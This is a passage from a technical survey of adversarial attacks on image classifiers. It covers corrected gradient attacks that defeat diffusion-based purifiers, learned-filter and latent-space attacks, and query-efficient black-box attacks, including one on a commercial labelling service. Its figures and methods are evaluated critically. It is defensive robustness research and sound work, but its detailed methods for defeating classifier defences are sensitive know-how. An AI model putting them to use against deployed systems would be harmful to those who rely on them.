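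- GDMP uses the original input at every step, but earlier attacks ignored the effect of the input on the loss through this guidance.
- DiffHammer's code computed gradients for long steps using images saved from short ones.
- Most attacks averaged over only 10 to 20 draws of the noise. The variance of the gradient kept falling until about 64 draws.

Kassis and colleagues' own implementation, DiffGrad, fixes these faults. How much it strengthens the attack depends on which earlier attack it is compared with. In the older test, which purifies the final image once, AutoAttack with DiffGrad left DiffPure with 48.05% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Kassis and colleagues emphasise that an earlier full-gradient attack by Liu and colleagues had left 62.11%, but the attack using the shortened purifier had already lowered accuracy to 48.28%, and DiffAttack to 46.88%. However, the new attack took only 10 optimisation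 steps, while earlier ones took up to 100.

The gain is larger under a stricter test. Liu and colleagues purified the final image 20 times and counted the attack as successful if any purified copy fooled the classifier. Their attack left accuracy at 56.25% on DiffPure and 40.97% on GDMP. With DiffGrad, accuracy was 30.86% on DiffPure and 10.55% on GDMP.

Missing gradients can also make a defence look much more robust than it is. MimicDiffusion generates its output from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. Differentiating through that guidance requires second derivatives, which common software leaves out by default. The reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.67%. With the missing derivatives restored, a pixel attack with no change of variables reduced it to 25.78% under a majority vote over 128 copies, and to 2.73% when a single misclassified copy counted as a success.

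Kassis and colleagues also used DiffGrad to rerun DiffAttack and DiffHammer. Under a majority vote, neither clearly beat plain AutoAttack on DiffPure. DiffHammer did worse on GDMP, leaving 25.39% accuracy where AutoAttack left 16.8%. On ImageNet, DiffAttack left 42.21% and AutoAttack left 32.81%. Kassis and colleagues conclude that what the two attacks add is unnecessary, which is mostly fair. But when one misclassified copy was enough for an attack to succeed, DiffHammer left 10.16% accuracy on DiffPure and AutoAttack left 17.19%. They dismiss such gaps as random variation, although this one is 18 of 256 images, more than twice its standard error.

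They support their position with a theorem that an attack with accurate gradients shifts the purifier's output distribution to make misclassification more likely. The proof shows that averaging gradients over many draws estimates the gradient of the misclassification probability. This holds for any differentiable random preprocessor, so it explains why the attack follows the right gradient, but not why diffusion purifiers in particular should fail. The evidence that they do fail comes from the experiments.

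### One purified copy or many

A random defence can classify the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Suppose each purified copy has a 10% chance of being misclassified. An attacker who submits the image ten times then has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. If the defender instead purifies the image ten times and takes a majority vote, the chance that at least six copies are wrong is about 0.015%.

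Voting can also hurt the defender. If each copy has a 60% chance of being misclassified, always as the same wrong class, a vote over 128 copies is wrong about 99% of the time. Voting makes the prediction much less random, so the attacker has to raise each copy's chance of error above roughly one half.

Kassis and colleagues measured both versions with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, using WideResNet-70-16, a large convolutional network, and a budget of 8/255. "Any copy" means one misclassified copy counts as a successful attack. All figures are robust accuracy.

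| Purified copies | DiffPure, any copy | DiffPure, majority | GDMP, any copy | GDMP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.16% | 35.16% | 8.59% | 8.59% |
| 10 | 17.19% | 39.45% | 7.03% | 16.8% |
| 128 | 17.58% | 47.72% | 5.47% | 32.81% |

The attack with 128 copies also averaged its gradients over 128 draws instead of ten, which gave it better gradients, but it still did worse against the vote. Voting therefore strengthens the defence as well as making measurements of it more stable. On DiffPure, voting also raised clean accuracy from 89.06% with one copy to 92.19% with 128.

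The attacks check for success at every step and stop as soon as they find one, so they can succeed by chance when the vote uses few copies. On ImageNet, Kassis and colleagues used only eight. If each copy had a 30% chance of being misclassified, again always as the same class, at least five of the eight would be wrong in about 6% of draws. Over 100 checks with fresh noise, such a vote would almost certainly occur at least once, even though the defence would usually classify the image correctly. With 128 copies this would almost never happen. The CIFAR-10 results, which used 128 copies, are therefore more reliable than the ImageNet ones. For ImageNet, the evaluator should repeat the vote on each final image with new noise.

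### The filter attack

Majority voting left the pixel attack with a lot of images it couldn't break, so Kassis and colleagues turned to the learned filters they had adapted from a watermark attack. In symbols, a filter F turns an image v into

F(v)(i, j) = Σ over (a, b) of Wᵢⱼ(a, b) · v(i + a, j + b)

Each weight Wᵢⱼ is the product of Kᵢⱼ and Cᵢⱼ, and the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. The attacker optimises Kᵢⱼ separately for each pixel, using a softmax to keep its entries positive. Cᵢⱼ comes from the original image and gives less weight to neighbours whose colour differs from the pixel's. This limits blurring across edges, where people would notice it.

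The four CIFAR-10 filters cover 5 × 5, 7 × 7, 5 × 5 and 3 × 3 pixels, which makes 108 weights per pixel, or 110,592 for the whole image if the colour channels share them. The free perturbation δ adds another 3,072 variables. This map therefore makes the search space about 37 times larger, whereas a frequency mask shrinks it.

Writing 𝓕 for the whole chain of filters, the attacker solves

minimise over all K and δ: E[ ℓ(𝓕(x + δ)) ] + c · max( LPIPS(x, 𝓕(x + δ)) − 0.05, 0 )

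Here ℓ is the classifier's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, computed after purification. E averages over the purifier's noise. The penalty is zero while the image stays within the LPIPS limit of 0.05. Outside the limit, the penalty dominates because c is 10⁸ on CIFAR-10 and 10⁴ on ImageNet. Adam updates the filter weights with a learning rate of 0.05 and δ with a rate of 0.008. On CIFAR-10, the attack averages over 128 purified copies and must win a majority vote over 128.

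The filters alone can't change a flat patch of sky, because an average of equal values is the same value. They also can't make a pixel brighter than its brightest neighbour or darker than its darkest. The free perturbation removes both restrictions.

The smoothness of the result depends on the weights the search finds. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ along a row, a filter leaves a constant change alone, halves a wave four pixels long and removes a wave two pixels long. Four such filters applied in sequence would reduce the four-pixel wave in each gradient step in δ to about 0.4% of its unfiltered size, since the filters act once on the gradient and again on the perturbation. But the filters start out leaving the image unchanged, and the objective has no term that directly rewards low frequencies. Kassis and colleagues show many of the resulting images but don't measure the spectrum of the perturbations,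 so "low-frequency" describes the attack's design more than its measured output.

### What the filters add

The table below compares AutoAttack on pixels with the filter attack. Both attacks used the corrected gradients, and the purifier, classifier and number of votes are the same within each row. AutoAttack's budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. DeiT-S is a vision transformer, and the WideResNets are convolutional networks.

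| Dataset and classifier | Purifier | Clean accuracy, majority | AutoAttack, any copy | AutoAttack, majority | Filter attack, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | DiffPure | 92.19% | 17.58% | 47.72% | 3.13% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | GDMP | 92.19% | 5.47% | 32.81% | 0.39% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | DiffPure | 77.02% | 12.11% | 29.69% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S | DiffPure | 77.34% | 21.09% | 32.81% | 0.00% |
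| ImageNet, DeiT-S | GDMP | 75.0% | 20.70% | 32.83% | 0.39% |

Kassis and colleagues don't report any-copy robust accuracy for the filter attack. It couldn't be higher than the majority-vote robust accuracy, because an attack that fools most of the copies has also fooled at least one.

Each test used 256 images, so 0.39% accuracy means that the model classified only one image correctly. Under the same vote, the filter attack lowered accuracy 30 to 45 points further than AutoAttack did. Using an adversarially trained classifier didn't help. A WideResNet-28-10 trained this way, with DiffPure in front, kept 0.78% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

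These gaps are too large to explain by chance, but they don't measure the effect of the filters alone, because the budget, loss and optimiser also changed. Kassis and colleagues didn't run the obvious comparison, a pixel search under the same LPIPS limit. Also, an attack that succeeds under the LPIPS limit isn't necessarily a counterexample to an ℓ∞ claim.

Another attack in the same paper suggests that the looser pixel limits matter a good deal. StAdv, which searches over small shifts in pixel positions, also has no ℓ∞ limit and also defeated the purifiers under a majority vote. Its distortion was hard to notice on CIFAR-10 but visibly damaged the ImageNet pictures, and the search stopped converging when Kassis and colleagues chose gentler settings. The advantage they claim for the filters is therefore better image quality on large photographs, not the ability to break the defence.

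Wang and colleagues also rate the filter attack as less effective than their own rival pixel attack, PGDTransfer, under the same LPIPS limit. However, they describe the filter attack as differentiating through a shortened purifier, whereas Kassis and colleagues used exact gradients, so the rating might not apply to the original attack.

PGDTransfer works without access to the target purifier. It runs PGD through a public diffusion purifier with fewer steps, averages over the noise, and submits the resulting images to other purifiers placed in front of the same classifier. With an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, it succeeded 80.4% of the time on average across five diffusion purifiers, JPEG compression and two simple filters. If that average gives each target equal weight, the attack's average success rate on the diffusion purifiers was at least about 69%, even if it never failed on the other three targets.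 This is strong evidence that searches over pixels can defeat diffusion purification too, at least without a majority vote.

### Frequency attacks that ignore the purifier

Searching over frequency variables isn't enough to break diffusion-based purification if the attacker leaves the purifier out of the search. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* tests attacks that change the Fourier transform of an ImageNet photograph. The transform represents the photograph as a set of waves, each with a magnitude (strength) and a phase (position). The attacker multiplies the magnitudes by one set of variables, adds another set to the phases, and can also add a perturbation to the pixels.

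Purification removed most of the effect of all five attacks in the study. The attacks reduced an undefended ResNet-50 to between 1% and 13% accuracy. With a diffusion purifier in front, accuracy was between 64% and 67%, compared with 70% on purified clean images. For ViT-B-16 and Swin-B, accuracy after purification was within about two points of that on purified clean images, even though the perturbations computed on these networks lay mostly at middle and low frequencies.

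The paper takes this as evidence that purification handles attacks across the spectrum. But the attack's loss includes only the classifier, so the search apparently didn't account for the purifier. The loss also heavily penalises distance from the original, so it tends to produce images just past the decision boundary. A small change during purification can move such an image back across the boundary, much as an imperfect projection undid the first latent attack on Defense-GAN. The results therefore apply to attackers who don't know about the purifier, and they don't conflict with those of the filter attack, which optimises against the complete defence.

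### A purifier that seems to resist

*TARO* contains the nearest thing to an independent test of the filter attack, and it proposes a defence that seems to survive it. Its purifier treats cleaning the image as an optimisation problem. At each of 20 steps, it adds both a small and a large amount of noise to the current image and denoises the two versions separately. The lightly noised version gives a detailed estimate u_f, and the heavily noised one gives a coarse estimate u_c. The purifier then moves the image towards

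u_c + γ(u_f − u_c)

with γ slightly above 1, so that it exaggerates the detail missing from the coarse estimate. The version tested against the filter attack, TARO-2-AA, also borrows a component from an earlier defence called AAOpt. This is a network trained on adversarial perturbations, which helps the purifier recognise and remove them.

The table below shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10, using 20 purified copies and 100 attack steps. DiffPure-EDM is DiffPure with a newer diffusion model. In the last column, the attacker computed adversarial images against DiffPure-EDM and then submitted them to each purifier.

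| Purifier | Attack computed on this purifier | Attack computed on DiffPure-EDM |
|---|---|---|
| One-step denoising | 0.0% | Not tested |
| DiffPure-EDM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AAOpt | 85.41 ± 4.4% | 93.2 ± 2.9% |
| TARO-2-AA | 90.10 ± 1.5% | 94.7 ± 1.4% |

The first two rows support Kassis and colleagues' main result, since a different team found that the filter attack completely defeats standard diffusion purifiers. The other rows are based on 64 images in each of three trials, which is enough to distinguish 90% from zero, but the gap between TARO-2-AA and AAOpt is only about nine of 192 evaluations. *TARO* doesn't report a result for TARO without the AAOpt component under this attack.

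A bigger worry is whether the attack used the right gradient. Standard attacks have often failed against defences that run an optimisation loop, as this purifier does, because they didn't differentiate through the loop properly. *TARO* gives the example of CLIPure, another purifier of this type. Reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.1% for one version and 88.0% for another, but both fell to 0.0% when the attack differentiated properly through the loop.

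TARO-2-AA's own loop can mislead an attacker in a similar way. Each step changes the image by an amount that depends on the networks' outputs, but the published algorithm treats those outputs as constants when computing gradients. Differentiating through the code as written therefore gives the identity as the derivative of every step. Backpropagating through all 20 steps this way gives the same gradient as BPDA, even if the attacker keeps the rest of the computation intact.

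*TARO* checks for this problem by running PGD without treating the denoisers' outputs as constants, which lowered TARO-2-AA's accuracy only from 86.91% to 85.86%. But that version of PGD used a one-step approximation to the gradient through the loop. A separate AutoAttack test on 128 images went through the full loop and left accuracy at 87.50%. The paper does not report whether that test still treated the outputs as constants, or how the filter attack computed its gradients. Until someone runs the filter attack through all 20 steps with the networks' derivatives included, the 90% figure is weak evidence that this purifier is robust.

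## What does a transformed search gain when the attacker has no gradients?

A black-box attacker can either query the target model or compute the attack on a substitute model and transfer it to the target. A change of variables can help a query attack by reducing the number of directions to test. It helps a transfer attack if the new variables exclude changes that affect only the substitute.

### How many directions a query attacker has to test

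Suppose the model returns class scores. The attacker adds a small multiple μ of a unit direction u to the image, queries the model, and divides the change in loss by μ. The result is approximately u · g, the slope of the loss along u, where g is the gradient the attacker cannot see. After testing B directions that are perpendicular to each other, the attacker's estimate is

ĝ = Σᵢ (uᵢ · g) uᵢ

This is the projection of g onto the tested directions, so the squared cosine of the angle between ĝ and g is ‖ĝ‖²/‖g‖². Now let the attacker draw the directions at random from an m-dimensional subspace, such as the low-frequency patterns, and let ρ be the share of the gradient's energy (its squared length) that lies in this subspace. Each direction captures 1/m of that energy on average, so

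E[cos²] = (B/m) · ρ

In the full d-dimensional space the same calculation gives B/d. The subspace therefore gives a better estimate only if ρ is greater than m/d. A random subspace has ρ = m/d on average, so it doesn't improve the estimate.

A 224 × 224 pixel ImageNet image has 150,528 values. Keeping the lowest quarter of the frequencies in each direction leaves 56 × 56 × 3 = 9,408 coefficients, one sixteenth as many. Suppose these coefficients hold half of the gradient's energy and the attacker tests 100 directions.

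| | All frequencies | Lowest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 150,528 | 9,408 |
| Share of the gradient's energy | 1 | 0.5 |
| Expected squared cosine | 0.00066 | 0.0053 |
| Typical cosine | 0.026 | 0.073 |
| Directions needed for a squared cosine of 0.0053 | 800 | 100 |

For a step of fixed ℓ2 length, the loss rises in proportion to the cosine between the step and the gradient, so each low-frequency step raises the loss about 2.8 times as much as a step drawn from all frequencies. Restricting the search to the low-frequency subspace caps the squared cosine at 0.5, but an attacker using all frequencies would need about 75,000 directions to reach that value.

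Many services return only the top label. The attacker then starts from an image on the decision boundary and queries whether a small step along u leads to the wrong class, which gives the sign of u · g. Multiplying each direction by its sign and adding the results gives an estimate of g whose expected cosine with g is about √(2Bρ/πm). The square of this cosine is 64% of the corresponding value when the service returns scores, and the subspace helps under the same condition as in that case.

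### Low-frequency queries

In one experiment, *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* added random noise of fixed length to 1,000 ImageNet images and counted the errors an undefended ResNet-50 made. Noise from the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction caused the most errors, and noise from the full space caused the fewest. To first order, the mean squared change in loss from such noise is proportional to ρ/m, which also determines the quality of a gradient estimate. However, the noise was much larger than the steps a query attacker takes.

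The other experiment restricted Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack to the same lowest eighth. The attack still always succeeded, but its mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change per pixel value, rose from 2.78 × 10⁻⁵ to 6.94 × 10⁻⁵. If the decision boundary is locally flat, restricting the search multiplies the smallest possible squared distance by 1/ρ, so the ratio of the two errors suggests ρ is about 0.4. This is far above the 1.6% of dimensions that these frequencies make up, so the condition holds, and the formula predicts that the same accuracy would take about 26 times fewer directions.

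The measured savings are much smaller. The paper adapted two query attacks:

- The boundary attack uses only labels. It starts from a misclassified image of random noise and moves it towards the original. At each iteration it adds noise, takes a small step towards the original, and keeps the result if the model still gets it wrong. The new version adds only low-frequency noise.
- The NES attack uses scores. It estimates the gradient from the losses at randomly perturbed images and takes projected gradient steps. The new version draws these perturbations from the lower half of the frequencies in each direction.

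| Attack on an undefended ResNet-50 | Goal | Median queries, all frequencies | Median queries, low frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary attack | Any wrong class, MSE below 0.001 | 4,020 | 1,128 |
| NES | A chosen class, ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 | 22,389 | 12,444 |

The NES attack kept a quarter of the dimensions, so the formula limits its gain to a factor of four. Its actual gain was 1.8. The boundary attack used 3.6 times fewer queries, but its low-frequency version also kept the noise step at a constant size, which let it make one query per iteration instead of two. That change could account for a factor of two, which would leave a factor of about 1.8 for the restriction to low frequencies. An MSE of 0.001 is also a loose target, since it corresponds to a typical change of eight levels per pixel value, while the white-box attack needed a change of only 1.3 levels.

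The best number of frequencies varied between images, so the boundary attack started with four frequency cutoffs in parallel and dropped the less successful half every 500 iterations. With more frequencies, the distortion fell quickly for about 2,500 iterations and then stalled, while with fewer it fell more slowly but eventually became small. Under the dimension argument, the smaller subspace should have started faster, so that argument explains at best part of how this attack behaves.

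The ordinary boundary attack made no progress against two preprocessing defences, JPEG compression at quality 75 and rounding each colour value to 3 bits. The low-frequency version reduced the average MSE to about 0.001 after 30,000 queries. Neither operation has a useful gradient, but a query attacker doesn't need one, because each query runs the complete defence. Rounding can erase a small change before it reaches the classifier, and the attacker then learns nothing from the query, but this happens less often with coarse changes.

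The paper also reports an attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service. On a photograph whose top label was "dog breed", the low-frequency attack changed the label to "close-up". Its perturbation was fairly unobtrusive after 1,000 queries, while the ordinary attack hadn't found a small enough one after 8,000. The demonstration uses selected images and gives no success rate.

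### Squares and superpixels

Square Attack, the black-box part of AutoAttack, works on pixels and never estimates a gradient. It picks a random square, changes the perturbation throughout the square, and keeps the change if the loss improves.

Changing whole squares of pixels gives a pixel attack some of the benefit of searching a smaller space. If a unit-length change is spread evenly over an s × s square in one colour channel, and the gradient has the same value throughout the square, the expected squared slope is s² times that of changing a single pixel. If neighbouring gradient values are unrelated, it is no larger. Squares therefore help when the gradient is smooth, which is also when low frequencies help. Because a pixel attack can test structured changes too, a comparison with pixel-by-pixel noise, as in the NES experiment, overstates what an attacker gains by changing variables.

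*Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura and colleagues, 2025) replaced the squares with superpixels, which are connected patches of similar colour. The attack starts by perturbing every pixel value by +ε, the upper limit of the budget. It then goes through the patches of each colour channel in random order, flips the perturbation in one patch from +ε to −ε or back, and keeps the flip unless the loss gets worse. Once it has tried every patch, it divides the image into about four times as many. The attacker is therefore searching over the strengths of patterns fitted to each image.

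The attack was tested on 19 ImageNet models from RobustBench, most of them trained to resist attacks, with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and a limit of 1,000 queries. On an undefended ResNet-50, it left 87.3% of images misclassified, compared with 84.6% for Square Attack. The rates were 62.0% and 58.7% on a robust ResNet-18, and 29.9% and 27.4% on a robust Swin-L, a large vision transformer. The mean advantage over Square Attack was 2.6 percentage points. These percentages include images that the models already misclassified before the attack, so the share of images that the attacks changed from correct to incorrect is lower.

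The improvement is small, but Superpixel Attack is ahead on every model at 1,000 queries. Oe and colleagues also changed the search procedure, so the improvement isn't due to the patches alone. In a separate test on the robust ResNet-18, they kept the procedure fixed and varied the shape of the patches. Compact patches with little colour variation worked best.

### An autoencoder and nothing but labels

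Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, search the latent code of an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image into a code and reconstructs the image from it. With E for the encoder, G for the decoder and z₀ = E(x), the attacked image is

x' = x + G(z) − G(z₀)

The decoder's reconstruction error largely cancels in this formula, which returns the original image at z = z₀. The search uses labels only:

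1. Find a latent code whose image the model misclassifies, and bisect between it and z₀ to reach the decision boundary.
2. Test 30 random latent directions around the boundary point (more in later rounds), and combine them according to the labels to estimate which way the boundary faces.
3. Draw a semicircle from z₀ to the boundary point, in the plane given by that estimate, and search along it for a new boundary point.
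4. Repeat from step 2.

Every point on the semicircle is at least as close to z₀ as the old boundary point, so the latent distance cannot increase, but the distance between the images can still increase because the decoder is curved.

Subtracting G(z₀) removes the reconstruction error but doesn't enlarge the search space. Khine and colleagues claim that it expands the search from k dimensions, the length of the latent code, to as many as 2k, but their proof shows only that the set of all differences between two decoded images has at most 2k dimensions. In an attack on a given photograph, z₀ is fixed, so the attacker can vary only z, and the reachable images still have at most k dimensions.

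The most useful baseline is CGBA, a 2023 attack that uses the same semicircular search as the latent attack. CGBA searches for low-frequency perturbations, as the earlier QEBA did, so the comparison is mainly between two transformed spaces. HSJA and Sign-OPT search over pixels. The table gives the mean ℓ2 distance between the attacked images and the originals for an adversarially trained vision transformer on ImageNet.

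| Attack | Any wrong class, 1,000 queries | Any wrong class, 10,000 | Chosen class, 1,000 | Chosen class, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 24.0 | 5.8 | 77.4 | 72.1 |
| HSJA | 23.1 | 11.2 | 65.7 | 44.7 |
| CGBA | 9.5 | 3.4 | 66.1 | 40.5 |
| CGBA-H, a variant | 10.2 | 2.8 | 54.2 | 24.6 |
| Latent attack | 7.9 | 3.3 | 49.8 | 17.1 |

When any wrong class counts as a success, the latent attack leads modestly at 1,000 queries, but CGBA-H overtakes it by 10,000. Against an undefended vision transformer, CGBA also ended up closer to the original image, at a distance of 1.7 compared with 3.1 for the latent attack. A restricted search would behave this way if it found a direction quickly but couldn't reach the nearest adversarial images.

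The latent attack does much better when the attacker wants a particular class. It starts from the latent code of a picture of that class, and if the decoded image doesn't get the right label, it adjusts the code with up to 50 Adam steps on the cross-entropy loss. These steps need gradients from a classifier, but the paper's description of them doesn't identify which one. If it was the target model, the attack wasn't label-only on those images.

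Khine and colleagues also emphasise tests on convolutional networks in which their perturbations were eight or nine times smaller than CGBA's. But CGBA barely improved between 1,000 and 10,000 queries in those tests, and HSJA did much better than CGBA. Against a DenseNet121, for instance, the distances for a chosen class were 8.8 for the latent attack, 18.5 for HSJA and 77.4 for CGBA. A factor of two, as in the comparison with HSJA, is a more credible estimate of the gain over a pixel search.

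Results on face images show why the reconstruction error matters. Latent-HSJA, an earlier attack, submits images taken directly from a face generator. On identity recognition, their LPIPS distance from the original fell only from 0.061 at 5,000 queries to 0.053 at 10,000. The new attack reached 0.0029, using an autoencoder trained on ImageNet rather than on faces. But on gender recognition with 1,000 queries, Latent-HSJA had the lower distance, 0.052 against 0.111.

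### Scores that mislead the attacker

A defender can also interfere with a query attack by altering the probabilities the classifier returns. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) does this without changing the classifier. For each query, the defender computes the gradient an attacker wants, then looks for nearby probabilities that imply a gradient pointing away from it. The top class always stays the same. The total change in the probabilities is supposed to stay within 0.5, but it averaged 0.58 on ImageNet.

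Random noise in the answers would average out over many queries, but these alterations are deterministic, so repeating a query returns the same misleading scores. Suppose the attacker tests a small random step, and θ is the angle between the true gradient and the implied one. The two gradients then disagree about whether the step helps with probability

P(wrong decision) = θ/π

Over 100 steps of Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 images, θ averaged about 25 to 28 degrees. If the steps were random Gaussian ones, an angle of that size would lead to a wrong decision about 15% of the time.

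The defence reduced the success rate of Square Attack, run with 1,000 queries and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, from 99.4% to 30.7% on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and from 97.9% to 33.8% on an ImageNet vision transformer. Javeri and colleagues also tried two adaptive versions of Square Attack on the vision transformer. One, which averages over repeated evaluations as EOT does, succeeded on 24.0% of images. The other, Pendulum, which was developed against an earlier defence, succeeded on 30.1%. If the budget was the same, both did worse than the ordinary attack, so neither is a demanding test of the defence.

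A transformed search might do better or worse. An attacker who tests only low-frequency steps learns only about the low-frequency parts of the two gradients, and the angle between those parts can be larger or smaller than θ. The defence optimises over the whole image and doesn't control that angle separately. None of the four attacks in the main tests used a low-frequency or latent search.

The defence should not affect attackers who use only labels, because it leaves every label the same. After 1,000 queries to an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50, half of the images from Khine and colleagues' latent attack were within an ℓ2 distance of 4.5, and Javeri and colleagues allowed Square Attack a distance of 5 on ImageNet. The latent attack would get the same labels with the defence in place, so it should still break about half of the images within a distance of 5. The defence therefore protects against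 attacks that use scores, but it does not make the classifier itself harder to fool.

### Why a restricted perturbation can transfer better

In a transfer attack, the attacker has exact gradients for a substitute model but not for the target. To first order, a perturbation of fixed ℓ2 length along the substitute's gradient g_s raises the target's loss in proportion to the cosine between g_s and the target's gradient g_t.

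Split both gradients into a low-frequency part and the rest. Let ρ_s and ρ_t be the low-frequency shares of their energy, c the cosine between the two low-frequency parts, and c' the cosine between the remaining parts. Then

cosine using all frequencies = c√(ρ_s ρ_t) + c'√((1 − ρ_s)(1 − ρ_t))

cosine using low frequencies only = c√ρ_t

With ρ_s = ρ_t = 0.4 and c = 0.3, restricting the perturbation raises the cosine from 0.12 to 0.19 if the two models' fine-detail gradients are unrelated (c' = 0), but lowers it from 0.30 to 0.19 if the models agree as well on fine detail as on what the restriction keeps (c' = 0.3). The number of dimensions appears in neither formula. A restricted search transfers better when the models agree mainly on what the restriction keeps, which would explain why the frequency masks of Sharma and colleagues helped attacks to transfer.

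A generative model may impose a similar restriction. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, count eighteen published attacks that use diffusion models against image classifiers. In one established method, the attacker runs the denoising process backwards to find a photograph's latent, changes the latent slightly, and then denoises it. Another adds the classifier's gradient to the denoising steps to steer the image towards misclassification as it forms.

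### Latent Transfer Attack

*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) skips the denoising and uses only the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The autoencoder compresses a 256 × 256 picture from 196,608 values to 4,096.

1. Encode the photograph to get z₀, and start the search at z = z₀.
2. Decode z, and make four copies of the picture with random resizing, interpolation and cropping.
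3. Compute the substitute classifier's average loss on these copies, and subtract a penalty for pixel values that differ from the original by more than 16/255.
4. Update z with Adam.
5. Every ten steps, blur z − z₀ slightly to remove localised artefacts.
6. Stop after 150 steps and submit the decoded picture to the target.

The random copies are a form of EOT and keep the attack from depending on one way of resizing the image. Shaar and colleagues ran the attack on 1,000 ImageNet images and compared it with six pixel attacks designed to transfer.

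With a ResNet-50 as the substitute, the latent attack fooled undefended models 89.9% of the time on average, compared with 83.4% for P2FA, the best pixel attack. The advantage came from the four transformer-type targets, where the latent attack averaged 86.5% and the best baseline averaged 72.8%. On every convolutional network except the substitute, at least one pixel attack did better than the latent attack. For example, P2FA fooled a VGG-16 98.2% of the time, compared with 92.8% for the latent attack.

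The gains against defences are larger. The table gives success rates for two substitute models, using the best of the six pixel attacks in each row. The last row gives the typical (root-mean-square) change per pixel value, calculated from the average image quality that Shaar and colleagues report.

| Defence | Best pixel attack, ResNet-50 | Latent attack, ResNet-50 | Best pixel attack, VGG-16 | Latent attack, VGG-16 |
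|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 44.8% | 57.6% | 44.2% | 74.4% |
| HGD, a trained denoiser | 77.4% | 91.3% | 72.9% | 99.4% |
| NRP, a trained purifier | 57.7% | 77.3% | 45.3% | 93.7% |
| Randomised smoothing, a vote over noisy copies | 32.9% | 64.1% | 32.9% | 82.0% |
| DiffPure | 29.4% | 63.9% | 24.6% | 88.1% |
| Typical change per pixel value | 11 to 14 levels | 20 levels | 10 to 15 levels | 29 levels |

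Against the adversarially trained model, all six pixel attacks using the ResNet-50 substitute had success rates between 40.9% and 44.8%, although their rates on undefended models ranged from 52% to 83%. The most likely explanation is that the defended model gets many of these pictures wrong without any attack. If so, those errors also make up most of the latent attack's 57.6%, and subtracting them from every score would make its proportional advantage over the pixel attacks larger.

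### The latent attack uses more distortion

The comparison doesn't hold distortion equal. If no pixel value changes by more than the stated limit of 16 levels, the typical change cannot exceed 16 either. The latent attack's averages are 20 and 29, so many of its pictures must exceed the limit. The averages for all six pixel attacks are consistent with the limit.

The penalty is too weak to enforce the limit. It is ten times the average excess, so if every value in the picture overshot by a further 16 levels, the penalty would rise by only about 0.63. The classifier's loss can rise above 10 once the correct class has a probability below one in 20,000, so the search will exceed the limit whenever doing so raises the loss by more than the penalty. When Shaar and colleagues varied the limit from 4/255 to 32/255, average success stayed between 89.5% and 89.9%. The more likely reason is that the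 limit hardly constrained the search, though they take the result to mean that smaller budgets also work.

Part of the distortion comes from encoding and decoding the picture. Even with z unchanged, this alters the picture by about 13 levels per value but fools the models on only 10.2% of pictures. Khine and colleagues' formula, x + G(z) − G(z₀), would largely remove this part of the distortion and leave more of the budget for the attack.

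Tests of the attack's components suggest that the extra distortion helps the attack succeed. Optimising z with neither blurring nor random copies gave 96.8% success and changed pixel values by about 26 levels. Adding the blur reduced the distortion to 18 levels and success to 82.0%, slightly below P2FA's success rate, although P2FA changed pixel values by only about 11 levels. Adding the random copies as well raised success to 90.3% and distortion to 20 levels. Shaar and colleagues did not test any of these versions within the 16-level limit.

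LPIPS is also a reasonable measure, and it gives a fairer comparison than pixel differences. With the ResNet-50 substitute, the latent attack's average LPIPS distance was 0.235, against 0.232 for P2FA and 0.27 to 0.32 for the other five pixel attacks. With VGG-16, where the latent attack's success was most striking, its distance was 0.320, near the top of the pixel attacks' range of 0.249 to 0.321.

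All of these perturbations are easy to see. Eight people viewed pictures one at a time and judged whether each was an original. They accepted 91.5% of the clean photographs, 19.0% of the latent attack's pictures and 11.5% of P2FA's as originals. They accepted 57.0% of the pictures from DiffAttack, a diffusion-based attack (not the purifier attack of the same name). DiffAttack also had the lowest LPIPS distance, at 0.124. With the ResNet-50 substitute, it succeeded against DiffPure 35.5% of the time and against randomised smoothing 40.6% of the time, more often than any of the pixel attacks, though its typical change of 17 levels was also over the limit.

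Shaar and colleagues attribute their attack's success to the smooth, low-frequency perturbations that the decoder produces. They confirmed that these perturbations contain proportionally less fine detail than those of the other attacks. But they didn't test a pixel attack with a low-frequency mask, which would also produce smooth perturbations. Running one with the same random copies and the same measured distortion would show whether the autoencoder contributes anything beyond smoothness.

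## Is the change of parameters needed, or would a better pixel attack do?

When a latent or low-frequency search beats a pixel attack, the pixel attack may just have been badly run. Before changing variables, the attacker should find out why the pixel attack failed. There may be few adversarial examples within the budget. If there are many and the attack misses them, there is often an easier fix than changing variables.

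### Signs of a masked gradient

Athalye and colleagues list four results that suggest gradient masking:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one, which has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images, as the first attack on Defense-GAN did.
- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.

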